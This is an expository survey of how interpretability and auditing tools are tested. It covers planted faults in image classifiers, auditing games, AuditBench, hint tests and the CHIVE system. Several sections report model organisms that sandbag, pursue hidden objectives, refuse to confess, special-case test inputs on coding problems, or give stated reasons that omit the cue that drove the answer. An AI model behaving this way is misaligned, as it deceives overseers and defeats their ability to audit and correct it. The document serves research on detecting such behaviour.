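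In the tiny network, the auditor could find the mistake by examining the direction's parts separately. Changing the first number alone never affects the output, and the second is 0 for every ordinary input. The parts are unlikely to separate so cleanly in a large model, so a successful patch there needs other supporting evidence, such as tracing which earlier components write the information and which later ones read it. A successful edit to a fact, made by changing the model's parameters, also needs such evidence. Makelov and colleagues argue that an edit can work by switching on an unused path, which would explain why other researchers successfully edited facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

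## Planting a known fault to see whether the tool finds it

The tiny network was a good test case because anyone could work out how it produced its output. Nobody can do that for a large model, but a tester can deliberately train a fault into one, which gives at least one known answer to check the tool's findings against. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with their husky classifier.

### The procedure

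A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Plant the fault, usually by training the model on altered data.
2. Confirm that the model has learned it.
3. Give the model and the tool to an investigator who doesn't know what the fault is.
4. Give the same model to an investigator without the tool. The difference between the two results is the tool's uplift.

The second step is easy to skip, but it matters because a tool that finds nothing is right if the model never learned the fault. The tester should also check that the behaviour goes away when its trigger does. For example, a medical model that was meant to recommend low doses only to Asian patients has learned a different fault if it recommends them to everyone. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) adds that a planted cue should look natural, which can conflict with making it strong enough for the model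 to learn.

Some of the models should have no planted fault. Otherwise, an investigator who reports a fault in every model would get a perfect score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial round that included clean models. A team had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and to estimate the probability that each was sandbagging. The team gave the three clean models probabilities of 15%, 15% and 30%. It caught one sandbagging model by reading its coding answers, which contained obviously deliberate mistakes. The other got very easy science questions wrong, but not consistently when the team ran them again, so the team called the evidence inconclusive.

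### Four bugs in image classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used planted faults to test 15 kinds of feature attribution. One fault was a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A classifier trained on these images then sorted empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the backgrounds.

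The researchers scored the heat maps by comparing them with an ideal map that covered the background and left out the animal. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient ideal, which took into account how each method marked an empty background. So the maps mostly showed this fault.

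The maps were less useful for the other three faults. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a classifier that had seen the right label, so the maps were useless for finding wrong labels. They may still have been accurate, because the classifier trained with wrong labels scored 88% on new pictures, against 94% for one trained without them, and the two had probably learned similar things. The third fault was a network with scrambled parameters, and guided backpropagation missed it, as it had in the 2018 test. For the last fault, the researchers gave pictures of clothes to classifiers trained on something else. Some of the maps would have misled someone comparing them by eye, because they looked like those from a classifier trained on clothes even though the two mostly ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

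In the accompanying user study, 54 people played the part of a quality tester at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for three kinds of map:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
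|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from attributions. That seems too harsh for the background cue, where the median fell from 4 to 2 with two of the three kinds of map. Still, some people recommended that classifier even though most said the map didn't highlight what they expected. People firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. Everyone in the study saw heat maps, so the results don't show what people would have decided from the predictions alone.

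### Cues that nobody suspects

Unlike a tester who has planted a cue, an engineer checking an unfamiliar model doesn't know where to look for one on a heat map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this matters.

In one experiment, a classifier estimated the age group of a hand from an X-ray, and the researchers added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the training images of children before puberty. They also tried two other cues, a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a classifier relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and had been classified into other classes, then counted how many moved to the class paired with the cue in training. They called a classifier faulty if more than 85% moved.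 A normal classifier had to stay below 10% for every cue and every class.

They then put the tag on images and compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. A good method should score high for the faulty classifier and low for the normal one, which ignores the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, classifier uses tag | Hand X-rays, classifier ignores tag | Dogs, classifier uses tag | Dogs, classifier ignores tag |
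|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the scores for highlighting the tag were nearly as high when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier relied on it, and for the gradient they were higher. An engineer looking at these maps would suspect the tag in both cases. Guided backpropagation scored best at highlighting tags that mattered, but it also highlighted irrelevant tags on hand X-rays more than the other methods did. This may be because it tends to draw edges. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

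An engineer who suspects the tag can choose an X-ray that has one, explain the output for the class associated with the tag, and check whether the map highlights it. Without that suspicion, the engineer may never look at an image that has one. If 2% of the images on file have a tag, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), in which case no map from the sample could highlight it. For images without the tag, the maps from faulty and normal classifiers did differ, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But an engineer usually has no normal classifier to compare with.

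Not knowing the cue is an even bigger problem with TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept. The user supplies the concept as a set of example pictures, so nobody can test for hospital tags without first thinking of them. When the researchers looked only at TCAV's scores for ordinary medical concepts, they couldn't tell the faulty classifiers from the normal ones.

A second user study, with 200 people, included the comparison that the first one lacked. About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some knew that the classifier might rely on spurious cues and others didn't. The median ratings are on the same scale as before:

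| Display | Not warned, normal | Not warned, faulty | Warned, normal | Warned, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues therefore describe all the methods as ineffective for people without a warning. But for those people, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV did this without lowering the normal classifier's rating. The explanations seem to have made people doubtful, which might prompt a careful engineer to investigate but wouldn't stop a release.

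### From rifles to hidden objectives

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 blog post giving another writer's account of Olah's views, describes how a team he led at OpenAI measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly modifies a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that tools that worked reliably against an opponent would also catch problems that arose by accident.

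In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a version of the game with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. One technique was a sparse autoencoder, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the success to teams inspecting its features. But the result is weak evidence about what any single tool added, because it comes from one model and four teams, with several techniques in use.

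Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the main round of the sandbagging game, investigators could not identify the sandbagging models from their outputs alone. Games with people are also hard to repeat, because anyone who has learned the answer can't play again. Bricken and colleagues solved this by replacing the teams with language-model agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

### AuditBench

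Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to compare many tools on many models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain settings. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

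There were four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. All 56 were also trained not to confess when asked about the behaviour, and in each pair this training worked better on one model than on the other.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

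| Tools available | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
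| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the target model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In the second technique, it writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in the third, it continues a reply whose first words were chosen for it. Used alone, these techniques gave no benefit over ordinary chat. They helped when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

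Tools that read or change a model's internals gave small gains on some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Success stayed at about 34% on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, agents did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful of these tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and honesty steering, which pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, made results worse overall.

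The type of model mattered at least as much as the tool. On the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none did more than 2.1 points better. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on the others. The gap is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour reproduces parts of them when it continues raw text. An accidental fault would rarely come with such documents, so much of the top tool's lead may come from how the researchers planted the faults.

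The scoring is also generous. One right guess in ten counts as a success, with no penalty for the nine wrong ones, but in real use somebody would have to follow up all ten. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that had none.

In one case study, a sparse autoencoder helped agents notice that the target model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Agents with chat alone noticed this in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 of 16 when they also had the autoencoder, which had features related to AI governance and criticism of government. This model was one of the 12 the researchers had set aside for developing their tools, so the result is weaker evidence than a success on a model they had not used. Agents noticed the scepticism more often with activation oracles (14 of 16 runs) and with two of the tools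 with generated prompts (15 of 16 each).

### Why useful evidence didn't help the agent

Before the full trials, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without generated prompts, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the first words of the target's reply, they often picked words the target would have said anyway. Generated prompts helped so much because they did work that the agents neglected.

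Tools could also distract agents from a better approach. In runs where agents read Petri's summaries, they questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of those runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. They found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering was worse because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

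Finally, an agent could see the right evidence and not understand what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the answer, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. The engineers in the X-ray example face the same difficulty. Testing a suspicion is fairly easy, but an unfamiliar clue may fit hundreds of possible faults.

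This gap may already have narrowed somewhat, as Sheshadri and colleagues expected, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and newer agents are more capable. An agent that always tries its tools would remove the first cause. The false confessions are harder to fix, because even a better investigator would have to rule them out.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these results rest on the assumption that a tool that finds a planted fault would also find an accidental one. There is good evidence that planting can make a fault too easy to find.

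Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. This difference often reflected the planted behaviour, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, converting the difference into words produced "stocks" and "investments". For a model trained to love cats, the researchers added the difference back into its activations and asked for a joke about a barista, which produced a "cozy cat coffee".

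An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted because all the training examples for a behaviour shared a subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the behaviour less well. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once, so a fault it causes may leave no such trace. An auditor also needs the original model for this comparison, and a newly released model may have no suitable original.

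Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Without this adjustment, a tool might do better on one model because its quirk was stronger.

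Even so, the results varied widely with how the model acquired the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that learned it directly, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers blended it into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. The researchers also trained "student" models on text written by the models with quirks. Students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did, but the oracles identified the students' quirks only 16.3% of the time. The figure fell to 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

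No simple rule predicted which models would be easy. The ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model, although the blended version was usually among the hardest. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in unrelated text, but even this remedy was unreliable. In eight comparisons, it clearly lowered the oracles' success twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. These models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were trivial, so the percentages probably won't apply to large models. But the results do show that a tool's score on one planted fault can depend mostly on how the fault was planted.

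Planting a fault can also damage the model, which makes the fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The models' original training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. An auditor would learn little from questioning it, but the test is also unrealistic because no developer would release a model like that. The researchers then retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, which preserved more of their general ability. The logit lens, a tool that converts an activation into the words it makes more likely, tended to be more useful for revealing the rule in models that had recovered more of their ability.

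Testers can't easily correct for this damage, because Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they planted biases in medical models. With a bias about Asian patients, the bias tended to show up more in a related tool's output when the model had more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). With a bias about women, it tended to show up less when the model had better general conversation skills (−0.40). Because these correlations involve different abilities and different biases, they can't show what caused the difference.

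A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a planted fault is either easier or harder to find than a natural one. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on equally strong faults planted in many different ways. If the tool works on only one of them, the result probably reflects the planting method more than the tool. Even a broad set includes only faults that somebody thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders on behaviours that nobody had planted. None of them gave any uplift, although all three had in earlier auditing games.

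## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

If a bank's model refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, it should approve the same application with the debts removed. A tester can check this without planting a fault in the model, so the method also works on behaviour that nobody deliberately built in.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model would do on a changed input. A test of it has four steps:

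1. The tester shows a predictor (a person or another model) an input and the model's output.
2. The predictor sees a changed version of the input and predicts the model's new output.
3. The predictor repeats the prediction, this time with an explanation of the original output.
4. The tester runs the model on the changed input and scores both predictions.

The explanation's contribution is the gain in accuracy from step 2 to step 3. Without step 2, an evaluator could credit the explanation for predictions that people would have made from common sense.

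Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed this kind of test in 2017. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal ran what they believed was the first one on machine learning models. Their participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, predicted the outputs of classifiers that classified movie reviews or predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In one task, called forward simulation, participants studied some examples and then predicted the model's output on a new input.

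The researchers balanced the cases that the model got right and wrong, so people couldn't succeed by giving the true answer. In the forward test, they used different examples for studying and testing, because some explanations include the model's output and would have revealed the answer. Without explanations, people predicted correctly 69.7% of the time in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added.

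| Explanation | What it shows | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five words or features | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the same output very likely | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar example the model has learned | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that changes the output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All four together | −2.1 | +7.4 |

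Only the prototype's 9.5-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.032). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data instead, only LIME's 11.3-point gain on census records was significant (p = 0.014). There were two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. All participants saw the explanations second, so practice may account for part of the gains. The prototype method uses its own classifier, so those participants were predicting a different model's outputs. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

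*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) later applied the test to explanations written by language models, using a language model to write the changed questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises that study for measuring accuracy only with explanations, with no baseline for comparison. It also objects to some of the questions. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The predictor must then say whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The explanation could be true and still not help, because the answer also depends on what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

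The choice of changed inputs therefore matters as much as the choice of explanation. The test can also compare kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare two: feature attributions put into words, and reasons that models themselves write.

### A theorem about feature attributions

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for many attribution methods, using a feature's score to infer how changing that feature would affect the model's output can be no better than guessing. For example, if income gets a positive score in a loan decision, a higher income might not raise the model's output.

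The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds the outputs of two simpler models, the method's scores for that model are the sums of its scores for the simpler two. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a sufficiently varied class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

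In an invented example, two loan models use only the applicant's income, and the comparison group has equal numbers of people at three incomes.

| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| £30,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £40,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For an applicant earning £30,000, a complete method must give income a score of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 in both models. But raising the income to £40,000 raises A's output to 0.8 and lowers B's to 0.1. Someone who sees only the score and predicts a rise with probability p will be right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, which averages one half for any p.

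The same problem occurs in models with many features, because SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy linearity. If a larger model adds A's output to contributions from other features, replacing A with B leaves every score unchanged, although the model now responds to income in the opposite way. Similarly, debt scored 0 in the earlier loan example, although removing it would have turned an approval into a refusal.

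The theorem shows that such models exist but not how often training produces them. An engineer who knows that the output always rises with income can rule out B, and the score may then be informative. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack either property. The gradient, for example, can show whether the output is rising or falling at the applicant's income, though it may mispredict the effect of a £10,000 change. Anyone who can run the model can more simply resubmit the application with the higher income.

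### Hint tests and stated reasoning

A language model can give a sensible reason for an answer that it actually gave for some other reason. A hint test looks for this by planting a cue:

1. The tester asks the model a question several times and records its answers.
2. The tester adds a cue that favours one answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and asks again.
3. If the model now gives the suggested answer much more often, the cue influenced it.
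4. The tester checks whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the cue.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) used such tests and found that models rarely acknowledged the cue. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) reported a similar problem in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

Karvonen and colleagues ran hint tests on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the cue was the user's own opinion. The other set came from a multiple-choice exam, with cues such as a check mark beside an option. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage, and the researchers then asked them why they had answered as they did. They also gave the conversations to Claude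 Opus 4.8 and asked it why the Qwen models had given those answers. The table shows how often the Qwen models and Claude each gave the cue as the reason.

| Explanation from | Forum, cue changed the answer | Forum, cue made little difference | Exam, cue changed the answer | Exam, cue made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
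| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

On the forum questions, the Qwen models' explanations almost never mentioned the cue's influence. Opus 4.8's explanations cited the cue every time, even when it had made little difference. Neither set of explanations could therefore be used to tell when the cue had mattered. Opus would have scored perfectly on a hint test that includes only answers the cue changed.

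Training can make models mention the cues that change their answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), by Hase and Potts, describes a model that changed its answer on a moral question from "yes" to "no" to match the user's opinion. Before the training, its reasoning didn't mention that opinion. Afterwards, it argued for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user, and answered "no". A reader could then correctly predict that the model would answer "yes" if the user hadn't given an opinion.

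This may not carry over to other kinds of explanation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a result from the same paper in which a method gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. A hint test has one known cue and one known effect, so a model could learn to mention suspicious cues without getting better at explaining anything else.

Mayne and colleagues add that newer models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to test. Karvonen and colleagues had this problem with the larger Qwen model. It so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer on the exam that they had to let some cues point to the correct answer.

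Models can also give misleading reasons when no one has planted a cue. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning included the claim that the show was a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

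### How CHIVE investigates unplanned behaviour

The experiment with the list of shows came from CHIVE, a system that Karvonen and colleagues built to find surprising behaviour and identify its causes by editing prompts. It has four stages:

1. **Sample.** The model under study responds 30 times to each prompt. In the main evaluation there were 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
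2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. Behaviour rated 3 or higher goes forward if it appears in at least 30% of the responses. Opus also writes a yes/no question for recognising it, which stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model uses the yes/no question to count how many show the behaviour.
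4. **Verify.** A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers average five such scores and keep investigations with an average of at least 8.

In one investigation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, it therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Its other experiments narrowed down the cause:

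| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | About 17% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |

The pair of names seems to have misled the model, since other names that suggest limits also caused many mistakes. The rest of the program had little effect on the mistakes.

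Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the agent's written explanations, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard results in between, which makes random variation less likely to put a claim in the wrong group.

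The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from ideas the agent thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur when an agent repeated the edit. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### No uplift from three tools

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read activations. A predictor, usually Opus 4.8, received the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also call one of the tools up to five times. It could send questions to an activation oracle, get descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) for up to 32 tokens per call, or get the labels of the 15 most active sparse autoencoder features at each of up to 32 tokens.

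Each score below is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

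None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, when they let Qwen3-8B reason before answering, and when they restored all the claims they had filtered out. Opus's score stayed within 0.012 of its score from reading the conversation alone when it was allowed 2 to 10 tool calls, or 16 to 64 tokens per call. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool without finding any that helped.

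The tools did change the predictors' answers. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually towards "this edit won't matter". These changes lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

In one case, the NLA misled the predictor, Opus. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to examples of famous streamers. Opus took this to mean that Gemma had chosen xqc because he was famous, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor that saw only the conversation noticed where the name came from.

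Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because they rarely showed how the cause and the behaviour were connected. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both, but a judge found NLA descriptions that explicitly linked the two for only 3 of 479 true claims. Less direct clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues are some evidence, but the conversation already provided almost all of the same information. Adding them to the original predictions improved the score by only 0.001.

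This could also explain why the tools did better in auditing games. A planted behaviour often leaves traces of something unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, so the investigator has to work out which of many ordinary details mattered.

It isn't clear whether better tools could find the connection. The connection may depend on the model's parameters or on how several layers work together, in which case reading activations may never be enough. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA activations from 28 layers and from earlier positions in the text. Most of its scores improved, but it got no better at showing whether a hint had caused a wrong answer, which is consistent with this possibility.

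### Objections to the CHIVE test

Engineers normally do more than read activations. They may also change them and watch what happens, as when researchers replaced a planned rhyme. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow this because editing the prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations would nearly reveal it. Their result therefore applies to reading a tool's output, not to using the tool in an experiment.

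Nobody knows how high a score is possible, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone runs the edit. If the predictors had already extracted everything predictable from the conversation, even an excellent tool would have shown no uplift. But there seems to have been some room for improvement. The researchers trained the two Qwen models on the results of thousands of CHIVE experiments about their own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, these models scored slightly higher (by 0.015 and 0.033) than Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone.

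The task is also artificial, because anyone who can run the model would make the edit and see what happens. Engineers most want these tools for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues agree but argue that a test needs known answers, and that failing on easy cases is a bad sign for harder ones. Their argument seems fair for questions about what caused a behaviour, but it is less convincing for questions about what information the model has, since an NLA can reveal a secret word without showing how that word affects the model's behaviour.

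Another defence of the tools is that they suggest ideas that an engineer can check by other means. The clearest examples come from the NLA audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases from these audits: the unexpected replies in Russian, the ignored tool result, the planned rhyme, and a model that kept returning to a wrong answer it had memorised. They described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked two older Claude models for five possible explanations, ten times each.

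Both models usually named the published cause in their first three guesses. The lowest rate was 6 times in 10, for Opus 4.5 on the Russian replies. So people may not have needed the NLA to think of these causes. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, so they may have included the details that mattered. The models were also told about something strange, while an NLA might help someone notice it in the first place. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools could be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations.

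### Models' own explanations

Mayne and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about a different aid, the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They tested 18 models on yes/no questions based on seven datasets. For one dataset, the models read a short description of a patient and judged whether the patient had heart disease. The changed inputs were usually other cases from the same dataset that differed in one or two details, so they were more realistic than invented edits.

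Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, predicted the answers with and without the explanations. To compare models that were easier or harder to predict, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

With explanations, the accuracy of predictions about Qwen 3 32B rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, a normalised gain of 10.26 / 28.82, or about 0.36. All 18 models had positive gains, from 0.11 to 0.37. For the models with the largest gains, the explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors.

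Some cases were worse than the averages suggest. Explanations improved predictions much less on moral dilemmas than on diabetes cases (gains of 0.06 and 0.43), and some small models' explanations of their moral choices made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle.

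Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened 5% to 15% of the time. That label may be too strong, because the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

A model's explanation might help predict its behavior only because any sensible explanation would. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the strongest models in each family, the gain fell from 0.30–0.36 to 0.28–0.33. Because the drop was consistent, Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some special knowledge of themselves, though about nine tenths of the gain remained.

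Part of the benefit also came from reducing false predictions of change. In cases where the answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The two predictors that were most accurate without explanations gained about 5 percentage points from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12. None of the five was among the strongest models available, so an expert reader might gain less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, tested people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

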